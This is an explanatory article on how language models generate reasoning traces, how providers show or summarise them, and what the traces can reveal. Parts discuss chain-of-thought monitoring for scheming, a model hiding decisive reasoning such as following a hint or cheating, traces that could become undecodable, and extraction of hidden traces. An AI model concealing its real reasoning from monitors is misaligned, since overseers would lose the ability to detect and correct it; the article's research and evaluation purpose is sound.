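# What Can Be Inferred from Watching a Language Model's Reasoning Text

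## How reasoning text comes out of a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, a small piece at a time. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. Since 2024 developers have also trained such models to write out intermediate work before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and many products show it to the user, in full or shortened, while the model is still generating.

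Reasoning text began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just asked them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first model to do this without being asked, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gave an example in September 2026 in which someone asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. In its reasoning text, the model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, goes back, tries 3 and 7, and checks both conditions. It then gives a one-line answer.

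Seeing reasoning text appear on a screen gives readers the impression of watching someone think. How accurate that impression is depends on how the model produces the text.

### One token at a time

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has written reasoning text that ends with "5 times 5 is 25, which is too", and is about to generate the next word. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in 2025 and published its weights and dimensions, which makes it a convenient example.

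The program first splits the text, including the prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In R1, this vocabulary has 129,280 entries. Each token becomes a list of 7,168 numbers, and the lists then pass through 61 layers. Within each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second step transforms the list at each position separately. The layer then passes a new list of the same length for each position to the next layer. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations, and all of its computation takes place in them.

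From the last layer's list at the last position the program calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores correspond to probabilities. Perhaps "large" gets 60 percent, "big" 25 and "high" 10, and the other 129,277 tokens share the rest. Then a separate, much simpler procedure picks one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the version that most serving software uses. It can throw out unlikely candidates first. It then adds random noise to each remaining score and takes the highest total:

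t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ is the noise for that token, and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 0 the highest score always wins. The noise comes from a generator with a starting number, the seed, so the same scores and the same seed give the same token.

The program appends the chosen token, say "large", and repeats the process with the longer text. A trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 of these rounds. The same loop produces the final answer. R1 writes a marker that closes the reasoning, and whatever follows the marker counts as the answer.

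The program carries both the chosen token and a cache from one round to the next. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess models that can reason without writing, stresses what is lost when the token is chosen. If the last layer's list represented several plausible next steps, the model commits to one word and discards the rest. This is true of the last layer's output, but the cache stores lists derived from the activations at every layer for every earlier position, and attention uses them in later rounds. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, treat this cache as the model's hidden state. So something that the middle layers computed at the word "too" can affect a word forty tokens later without ever having appeared in the text.

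In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, the cache cannot carry information from a higher layer back to a lower one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information can move in that direction only through a written token. Long chains of dependent steps therefore have to pass through the text somewhere.

### What the training rewards

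*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes how the long traces came about. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which could only continue text, and first used reinforcement learning to make an experimental version, R1-Zero. In this training, a program scores the model's attempts, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more probable. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and also checked that the reasoning was between the right markers, but the score did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

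The arithmetic of the update shows what follows from that. Each attempt i with score rᵢ gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

and training raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt accordingly, within limits on how far one update may go. Say 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Now suppose that in one correct attempt the written steps really produced the answer, while in another the activations had settled the answer early and the steps were decoration. Both get +1.7. The formula has no term for the difference, and the checker has no way to detect it.

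The same pressure made the traces longer. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, while its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The traces came to include rechecking and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek had not asked for the added length or any of these features. When the company raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, length and accuracy both jumped.

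Researchers disagree about whether a trace from such training should be believed. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the model's activations, because training shapes both only indirectly, through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. They see this as an advantage, since a trace that nobody scores for looking good may contain things a polished answer would leave out, such as an intention to cheat. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. These positions are compatible, because a model can have no incentive to write misleading traces and still have none to write faithful ones. Something else has to keep the words close to their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues credit the earlier training on human writing, though they claim only that it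 leaves a model with a strong tendency to use language the way people do.

DeepSeek shaped R1's reasoning traces more directly than those of R1-Zero, which were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, and kept it even though it slightly reduced accuracy, because people prefer readable text. In a later stage, DeepSeek used a safety model to score the entire response, including the trace. Part of R1's chatty tone therefore exists because DeepSeek trained for it, and the tone alone is not evidence of how the model reached an answer.

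### Seventeen bits and 115,000 bits

R1's dimensions also allow a rough comparison between the amount of information a layer can hold and the amount that appears in the text. A choice among V equally likely options carries log₂ V bits.

| Quantity in DeepSeek-R1 | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token, at most | log₂ 129,280 | about 17 |
| One layer's activations at one position | 7,168 × 16 | 114,688 |
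| The same for all 61 layers | 61 × 7,168 × 16 | 6,995,968 |

The sources agree on these figures. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) lists the vocabulary, the width of 7,168 and the 61 layers for DeepSeek-V3, whose base model DeepSeek used to build R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms the width and the layers and rounds the vocabulary to 128K. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives a vocabulary of 129,280, taken from R1's configuration file. One layer's list therefore takes about 6,750 times as many bits as one token. Zhu and colleagues got a factor of about 2,700 for a narrower model, with 40,960 bits for the list and 15 for the token.

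The numbers compare storage, so they are not evidence that a model does thousands of times more thinking than it writes down.

The 16 bits per number come from the file format, and nobody has shown that the model uses all of them. R1's configuration specifies 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic, and at 8 bits per number the list shrinks to 57,344 bits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts only the "reliable bits" in each number, and presents even that count as a simplified upper bound. The 17 bits per token are also an upper limit. A token that had a probability of 90 percent carries about 0.15 bits, so most of the words in a fluent sentence carry very little information.

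The more basic problem with the ratio is that the model computes its activations from the text. Ten tokens can form at most 129,280¹⁰ different texts (about 170 bits), so the list at the tenth position can take at most that many different values, however much storage it uses. The partial products in long multiplication are similar. They can fill half a page, and although the two factors determine every digit, the partial products still take work to compute and are useful to have. Most of what the activations hold beyond the text is likewise a set of consequences of the text, in a form that the next layer can use.

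### What the text fixes, and for whom

If the weights are fixed, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. Anyone who has the weights, the full prompt and the raw trace can therefore recover the activations by running the whole text back through the model. This takes a single pass because the tokens are already known, and the random choices made during sampling no longer matter because the text records their results. Karvonen and colleagues use this method to check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

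One can also recover the text from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for practically all weights, two different texts produce different activations at the last position. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact text from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations match. Each text normally has its own activations, though coarse rounding can in principle give two texts the same ones.

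Numerical noise can change a model's output even when the prompt is the same and random sampling is switched off. Computers make small rounding errors when they add decimal numbers, and the errors depend on the order of addition. On a server, that order can change with the number of other requests in progress. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on making servers repeatable, lists other causes, such as cutting a long prompt into chunks or recomputing part of the cache. In models like R1, where each layer sends a token to 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on other people's requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times, with sampling off, and produced 80 different outputs.

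A tiny numerical error matters mainly when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, because it can change which one the model picks, and then all the text after it differs. A replay takes the recorded text as given, so an error at one token doesn't change the tokens that follow. When the provider and checker used the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

The prompt, the raw trace and the weights together determine the activations, apart from noise. Someone who has only the text cannot compute the activations, and for most commercial models only the provider has the weights. With an open-weight model such as R1, a computer can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again, but a person could hardly do this by hand, since each token involves 37 billion of the 671 billion weights. The layer outputs alone come to about 437,000 unlabelled numbers per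 token. Researchers can read some facts off these numbers with small trained classifiers called probes, but there is no full translation of them into steps of reasoning.

A summary reveals even less about a model's activations than the raw trace does. Many different traces could be shortened to the same summary, and different traces almost always go with different activations, so a reader can't tell from the summary which activations occurred. Feeding the summary into the model doesn't recover them, because it produces the activations of a model reading a summary. Users of the best-known products ordinarily have only summaries, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold their raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine.

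Some newer designs do more computation between tokens. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it writes each token. Raschka describes one, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice. The text still determines the activations in such a model, and only the amount of computation per token increases. An experimental method called Coconut feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input without choosing a token, so those stretches of reasoning leave no text to read.

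### Activations, trace and display

People use "reasoning" to mean three different things. The first is the model's activations, where the computation happens. The second is the raw trace, the full, unedited text the model generates before its final answer. The computation produces this trace, but the trace is also part of the computation because each token is fed back in as input. The third is the displayed reasoning, which is what the product shows the user. It may be the raw trace, a summary (usually written by another model), or a placeholder. A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others until someone has shown how they are connected.

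Reasoning text is readable if a person can follow it, faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer, and complete if it reports everything that mattered to the answer. None of these properties means that the reasoning is correct, since faithful text may well contain the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

Arguments arise over the difference between a faithful trace and a complete one. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The trace gives one reason to rule out A and another to rule out C, then arrives at B without mentioning the professor. If both the eliminations and the note moved the model towards B, the trace is faithful in what it says but incomplete. If only the note moved the model, the trace is unfaithful. Two different models could produce identical wording in these two cases, so a reader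 couldn't tell from the text alone which case applied.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, base their argument on this distinction between faithfulness and completeness. They use an older definition of faithfulness as the match between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. They argue that prose can never include everything involved in a widely distributed computation, so an omission alone proves nothing about the rest of the text. Others use the word more broadly. In Amii's explainer *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the researcher Alona Fyshe writes that a faithful trace should mention any hint that changed the answer, which makes completeness part of faithfulness. Much of the disagreement over whether traces are "unfaithful" depends on which sense people mean. The narrower sense is more useful to a reader because it separates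 false reports from partial ones.

Readability is by far the easiest of the three to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade raw traces from five reasoning models on difficult tests, counting only questions the models answered correctly. It graded legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Average scores ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent for legibility and from 95.3 to 99.4 percent for coverage.

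Coverage is a weaker standard than completeness. The trace that never mentions the professor would get full marks for coverage, because its eliminations are enough for a reader to reach B. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they left faithfulness out because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check a trace against it.

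## Find out what the display shows: raw trace, summary or placeholder

Emmons and colleagues graded raw traces, which users of the best-known products don't get. Anyone who reads a product's reasoning text should therefore first find out whether it is a raw trace, a summary or a placeholder. That depends on the provider, the model, and a setting that the app's developer chose and the user may never see.

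Some companies have hidden the raw trace since the first reasoning models came out. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT displayed a model-written summary instead. In January 2025, DeepSeek let users of its app read R1's whole trace as it appeared. Anthropic showed the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later, and for a while Google let developers read the raw traces of its Gemini models. Both companies switched to summaries in May 2025, Anthropic with its Claude 4 models.

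### What each provider returns

Developers use these models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send a prompt and get back a response with separate labelled parts for the answer and the reasoning.

OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, including GPT-6.2 Astra. By default the response contains no summary of the reasoning either, but a developer can request one by setting a parameter to "concise", "detailed" or "auto", where "auto" selects the most detailed kind the model offers. For the latest models, OpenAI may require the developer's organisation to verify itself first. The response can also include an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer can't read but can send back with the next request so that the model continues from its earlier work.

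Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes three display settings for the reasoning of Claude models. "Summarized" returns a readable summary in the reasoning field, and "omitted" leaves the field empty. "Updates", which is still in testing, also leaves the reasoning empty but returns short progress notes that some models write between actions. No setting returns the raw trace. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models default to "summarized", while Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and all the Claude 5 models default to "omitted". An app that relies on the default will therefore lose the summaries if its developer moves it from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

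Google calls its version thought summaries, and developers have to switch them on. Developers can also limit how much a Gemini model thinks, but the limit applies to the raw text, not the summary.

Open-weight models are different because whoever runs one generates the text on their own machine. R1 outputs its trace along with its answer, and nobody has to remove it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also output their raw traces. However, in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI tells developers not to show that text to end users and recommends a summary instead. So an app that runs on an open-weight model may not show its users the raw trace.

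This was the position in December 2026:

| Models | Reasoning text by default | What else the developer can get | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | None | A summary | No |
| Claude 5 models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview | An empty field | A summary; on some models, progress notes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary, if thinking is on | An empty field | No |
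| Google's Gemini models | None | A summary | No |
| gpt-oss | The raw trace | Any summary the developer adds | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models | The raw trace, for whoever runs the model | Any summary the developer adds | Yes |

A user who can't see the settings can get some clues from the text. The sample summary in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) has a short bold title, "Analyzing biological processes", followed by a tidy first-person paragraph. A raw trace is more likely to run for thousands of tokens, with abandoned calculations and changes of approach. These clues aren't conclusive, because a developer can reformat either kind of text.

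Readers can mistake progress notes for reasoning. Several recent Claude models can write a note before each tool call, such as running a search or editing a file. Anthropic says these notes are written for the person watching and gives the example "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." With the "summarized" setting, the notes come back in the same form as summaries of reasoning, so the developer can't tell them apart. OpenAI's models also write visible messages before and between stretches of thinking. A message to the user, like the final answer, is written for an audience, so it is weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer than a trace would be.

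### How a summary is made

Anthropic says that its summaries come from a different model than the one the developer called, and that the model doing the thinking never receives them. When the company introduced summaries in May 2025, it said that a smaller model wrote them and that only about 5 percent of traces were long enough to need one. Its current guide, however, describes all displayed thinking as summary.

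The thinking model never reads the summary, so a wrong number there can mislead the reader but can't affect the answer. The model does read back its raw trace, so a wrong number early in the trace can cause errors in everything after it. The summary has no effect on later turns of a conversation either. Along with the summary, the developer receives a "signature", which is an encrypted copy of the full trace, and sends it back with the next message. Anthropic's server decrypts it and restores the original reasoning for the model. If a developer types something into an empty reasoning field before sending it back, the server ignores the added text. Editing a displayed summary therefore doesn't test what the answer depended on.

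The summariser works while the first model is still generating, so the summary can stream to the screen in pieces. Gemini's summaries also arrive in pieces, followed by the encrypted signature, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide. The text that streams to the screen in these products is the second model's.

On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the display are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic says this detail is useful to developers refining their prompts. The shift from detailed to brisk text comes from how Anthropic produces the display, but other readers could mistake it for a sign that the model has made up its mind. Claude Mythos Preview's summaries start from the first token, so they have no such opening.

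Summarisers can also filter. OpenAI says that a summariser model in ChatGPT and its API reviews the trace and blocks harmful content. Separately from summarising, Anthropic withholds some parts of a trace on safety grounds and returns them as "redacted" blocks, which contain encrypted data and no readable text. A developer's program can detect such a block, but the app's user sees no text from it and may not notice a gap.

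Readers can't tell from the style of the result that it has been filtered and condensed. Summaries often use "I", as in "I should create a side-by-side comparison", even though the model that wrote the sentence was describing another model's work.

### Empty fields and stand-in text

OpenAI's 2025 guide to the Responses API shows a developer asking the model o4-mini for a joke. The response contains the joke, an empty summary and a count of 128 reasoning tokens. The model had written reasoning, but the summary was empty because the developer had not asked for one.

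The same blank can have other causes. According to Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of the guide, a Gemini response always carries the encrypted signature, even after very little reasoning. The summary may still be empty because the developer turned summaries off, the model reasoned too little to summarise, or the reasoning consisted of something like an image. Recent Claude models can skip thinking on an easy question, and the response then has no reasoning block, whatever the display setting.

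Sometimes the summary is missing when it should be there. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that o3 and o3-pro left out summaries they had explicitly requested. A reply describing the issue's status inside OpenAI said this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. Removing the tools made summaries more reliable, but that doesn't help someone who wants to watch a model use tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, from 2026, someone who investigated the complaint got empty summaries from gpt-5.2, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-mini with the "concise" setting, while "auto" and "detailed" still worked. On Google's forum, a user reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had stopped returning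 summaries for requests that used to return them, unless the response was streamed.

These reports from individual developers show that the same model, given the same question, may display reasoning one week and none the next for reasons unrelated to how it reached its answer. They don't show how common the faults are.

A placeholder is text that appears in place of reasoning or a progress note. In Claude's API, for example, if a response hits its length limit soon after a tool call, the last block can consist of the fixed sentence "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished." That sentence comes from the system around the model, so it is no better evidence about the model's reasoning than an error message.

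When the reasoning field is empty, the token count usually shows why. If the provider reports zero reasoning tokens, the model wrote no reasoning. If it reports several hundred, the model wrote reasoning that the reader can't see. Someone using a finished app often can't see the count, and without it they can't conclude anything from the empty field.

### Estimating how much is missing

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part that outsiders can't read, and report its length in tokens. The count is called thinking_tokens in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, reasoning_tokens at OpenAI and "thoughts token count" at Google Cloud. In Google Cloud's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash uses 908 thinking tokens on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, which can be solved in one line by factoring the left side as (x + 2)².

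To compare the summary with the trace, divide the length of the one by the length of the other:

displayed share = tokens in the summary / reasoning tokens billed

Suppose the bill lists 8,000 reasoning tokens and the summary runs to about 1,200 English words. At the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, the summary is about 1,600 tokens, or a fifth of the billed total. A token-counting tool gives a more accurate figure, but the rough one is enough for most purposes.

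A summary's length should be compared with the number of reasoning tokens billed, not with the total output, which includes the answer. The sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of its developer guide, has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the answer. The reported figure is also not always the length of one continuous trace. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work on each question and bills for all of it. Claude's progress notes count towards the output total at their full length, although the developer receives only a summary of each.

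The result compares only lengths, so it doesn't measure how much of the original trace the user saw. In the example, the summary is a fifth as long as the 8,000-token trace, but another model wrote it, so the user may not have seen a single sentence of the original. A low ratio can be harmless if, for instance, the model repeated a multiplication five times to check the answer, because a good summary could reduce that to one line and lose almost nothing. For another trace of the same length, a summary with the same ratio might leave out just one sentence, in which the model decided to trust a hint in the prompt, and that sentence might be the only one the reader needed.

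A summary can even be longer than the raw trace. OpenAI's guide includes a summary of about 75 words for the question "What is the capital of France?" It describes wanting to be brief and considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm. The answer is six words long. If the raw trace was also only a few words long, most of the summary is padding.

Users can't verify the bill, because counting the tokens requires the trace, which reaches them only in encrypted form. The replay method of Karvonen and colleagues doesn't help, because it requires both the text and the weights. Developers can limit the charge by capping total output tokens, but the cap doesn't help them check whether a response billed at 8,000 tokens really used 8,000. If the cap is low, they may also pay without getting an answer. OpenAI warns that a model may use up the whole allowance on reasoning before it writes any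 visible answer, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

The provider counts the tokens and is also paid by the token, and a reader who uses the count as evidence is relying on the provider's word. None of this is evidence that a provider has overcharged anyone.

### What summaries leave out

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries users see.

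In one of its own examples, OpenAI asked o3 for the main differences between photosynthesis and cellular respiration. The resulting summary describes a plan for a side-by-side comparison of formulas, energy flow, locations, reactants and electron carriers. It gives no formula, location or reactant, and refers to the two subjects as "certain processes". A reader learns how the model planned to lay out its answer, but couldn't tell from this summary if o3 had confused two electron carriers in its trace and then corrected itself.

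Anthropic's guide has an example at the other extreme. A developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists every step of Euclid's algorithm:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The divisor is 21, and a reader can check each line, so this summary is as good as any raw trace for judging whether the answer is right. It is less useful for finding out what the model did. The summary would fit a trace made up of only these three lines, but it would also fit one that began with a failed attempt to factor both numbers.

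Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but gives no measurement of how well. Which ideas are key also depends on the reader. Someone checking whether the model considered the right formula needs different sentences from the trace than someone checking whether it noticed it was being tested. The summariser selects what to keep without any information about what the reader is looking for.

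Whether the display shows the raw trace or a summary matters most when something is missing from it. Take the earlier example of the multiple-choice question with a note from a Stanford professor. Suppose the raw trace includes the clause "the professor says B, so that is probably right", and the summariser drops it as a minor point. The user sees an argument for B that doesn't mention the professor, and may accuse the model of concealing a reason it had written down. A statement's absence from a summary is therefore hardly evidence that the trace lacked it. If a statement does appear, that is reasonable evidence that the trace contained something like it, though the summariser is also a language model and can get things wrong.

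For the same reason, findings about raw traces may not hold for summaries. A summary may leave out features that researchers have studied in raw traces, such as the word "wait", repeated checks and odd mixtures of languages.

### The dispute over withholding the text

The companies' first reason is the content of the traces. OpenAI warns that a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal things the developer meant to keep private, such as the model's instructions. For example, a model asked for something dangerous may work through the details before it refuses, and a shop's customer-service bot may repeat the shop's discount rules in its trace before telling a customer that no discount is available.

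This reason justifies filtering the trace more easily than withholding all of it. It is weakest when developers read traces from their own test prompts, since they wrote the instructions that might leak. OpenAI has also accepted the risk in at least one case. When it released gpt-oss, it let anyone running the models read the raw text and left them responsible for protecting their users.

The second reason to withhold traces is to prevent copying. A company that has spent heavily on training a model to reason has good commercial grounds to stop others from distilling it, which means training another model on its output. A full trace is far more useful for distillation than a bare answer. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reports training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. The model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47 percent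 when DeepSeek trained the same model with reinforcement learning instead.

This reason also best explains the details of the current rules. OpenAI deletes the encrypted reasoning from a conversation when a developer switches to a less capable model or to another organisation's account, and calls this one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Any reply to such a request is a poor substitute for the trace, because it is a new text written afterwards for the person who asked.

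OpenAI gave a third reason for hiding the trace when it announced o1 in 2024. It wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user, and thought this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore decided not to train the trace to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want the public to see text produced without that training. It also cited competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

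DeepSeek's experience gives this argument some support. The company let users read R1's traces and also trained R1 to make them more readable, which is the pressure OpenAI had in mind. Experiments in which developers penalised reasoning text give further cause for concern. A summary can reduce some of the pressure to make the trace itself presentable, because it gives users something pleasant to read instead.

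But a company can hide a trace and still train on it, and outsiders who can't read the trace have one less way of noticing if the company starts doing so. The argument therefore supports a promise not to polish the trace, and it supports hiding it only when combined with the worry about content.

Developers have objected mostly for practical reasons. On the day o1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison complained that key details of how the model handled a complex prompt could be hidden from him, which he considered a step backwards. When Google replaced raw text with summaries in 2025, developers protested on its forum that they could no longer work out why a prompt had failed. Developers also pay for every token of the hidden text. The fuller opening lines on older Claude models partly addressed these complaints, but Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning by default.

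Researchers have a different objection. They can't properly study whether the most capable models' traces are faithful if they get only summaries. OpenAI has, in effect, responded with gpt-oss, whose raw traces it describes as meant for analysis and safety research. That has made a great deal of work possible on open-weight models, but the results may not hold for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, which are much more capable and were trained differently. For those models, outsiders depend on the few people the companies give access to.

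### Who reads the raw traces

Some outside evaluators have had access to raw traces. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June 2026 evaluation of the model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models, including raw traces, with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

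Since autumn 2026, evaluators have also worked inside two of the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Employee-like access would presumably include raw traces, though this is an inference from the general description.

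Even without a veto, Anthropic could keep evidence from the public. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

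On November 16, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's part bears most directly on reasoning text. Apollo, which studies whether models pursue hidden goals, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable. They probably couldn't answer the second question from summaries. Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that a developer can't safely keep building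 frontier models unless it can confidently claim that it would detect such reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, a six-week on-site review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme did not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI had set it up voluntarily.

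An ordinary user can at best learn general facts from the evaluators' work, such as how often a certain model's traces reveal that it is cheating, but not what the model wrote in that user's own conversation. Users who need the actual text behind a particular answer have to run an open-weight model themselves or use one through a service that passes on the trace unaltered.

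## Estimate how much of the work had to be written down

Even a complete raw trace can have little to do with the answer. A model asked for the capital of France may write a paragraph of reasoning first, but it could have answered "Paris" immediately, so the paragraph is weak evidence of how the model got the answer. If the model can't solve a problem without writing, its answer must depend on at least part of the trace. Before weighing any particular sentence, a reader should therefore estimate how much the model had to write.

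### The depth argument

Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for reading traces on the fact that a standard transformer can pass information down to a lower layer only through a written token.

Each of DeepSeek-R1's 61 layers can do many things in parallel, but it can't use the result of a later layer. A layer can fit in only a small, fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before, so a long series of such steps has to spread over many layers and may need more than 61. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it only gives the layers more positions to process in parallel. Once the model writes a token, the next pass through the 61 layers can continue from it.

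If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest chain of layers that can feed into the first token of the answer is

D = L × (T + 1)

For R1, D is 61 with no written reasoning and 6,161 after 100 tokens. A computation that needs a chain longer than D can't be finished by the time the answer starts. Korbak and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that written reasoning makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

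Readers can easily misjudge which problems need a long chain of reasoning. For example, finding the last digit of 7 to the power of 1,000 by repeated multiplication takes 999 multiplications. But the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four (7, 9, 3, 1), and 1,000 is divisible by 4, so the digit is 1. This shorter method takes only a few dependent steps, which fit easily into one pass through the model's layers.

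Now suppose a model is given a 600-digit number N that is the product of two secret primes. It has to square 3, keep the remainder after division by N, and repeat this a million times, each time squaring the last remainder. Someone who knows the primes can skip ahead, but no publicly known method lets anyone else do so. A million squarings in a row don't fit into 61 layers, so a model without a calculator would have to write down a great many intermediate results.

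The two problems look alike, but they differ in the shortest method available to the model. A reader who knows only the longer method will overestimate how much the model had to write.

### What the argument leaves open

The minimum number of written tokens implied by this argument can be very small. If a computation needs 600 successive layers, R1 can do it with nine written tokens, because ten passes through its 61 layers make 610. The trace may still run to 3,000 tokens. Some of them must have carried information the model used, but we can't tell which ones from this argument.

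It also doesn't show that the model uses words to mean what a reader takes them to mean. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use ordinary words in a way that nobody else can decode. Their "externalized reasoning property" therefore has two parts. A transformer must use its trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and people can understand that trace by default. The first part follows from the architecture. The second depends on how developers have trained models so far, and could stop being true even if the architecture stayed the same.

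Even a trace that is necessary and readable can omit what the reader most wants to know. In the multiple-choice question with the note from a Stanford professor, working through the options might take hundreds of tokens, but deciding to trust the professor takes hardly any depth. The model never needs to write that decision down, however hard the question is. Many motives and preferences can likewise affect a long piece of reasoning without requiring any themselves. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that when a model behaves harmfully on a hard task, the trace may still contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

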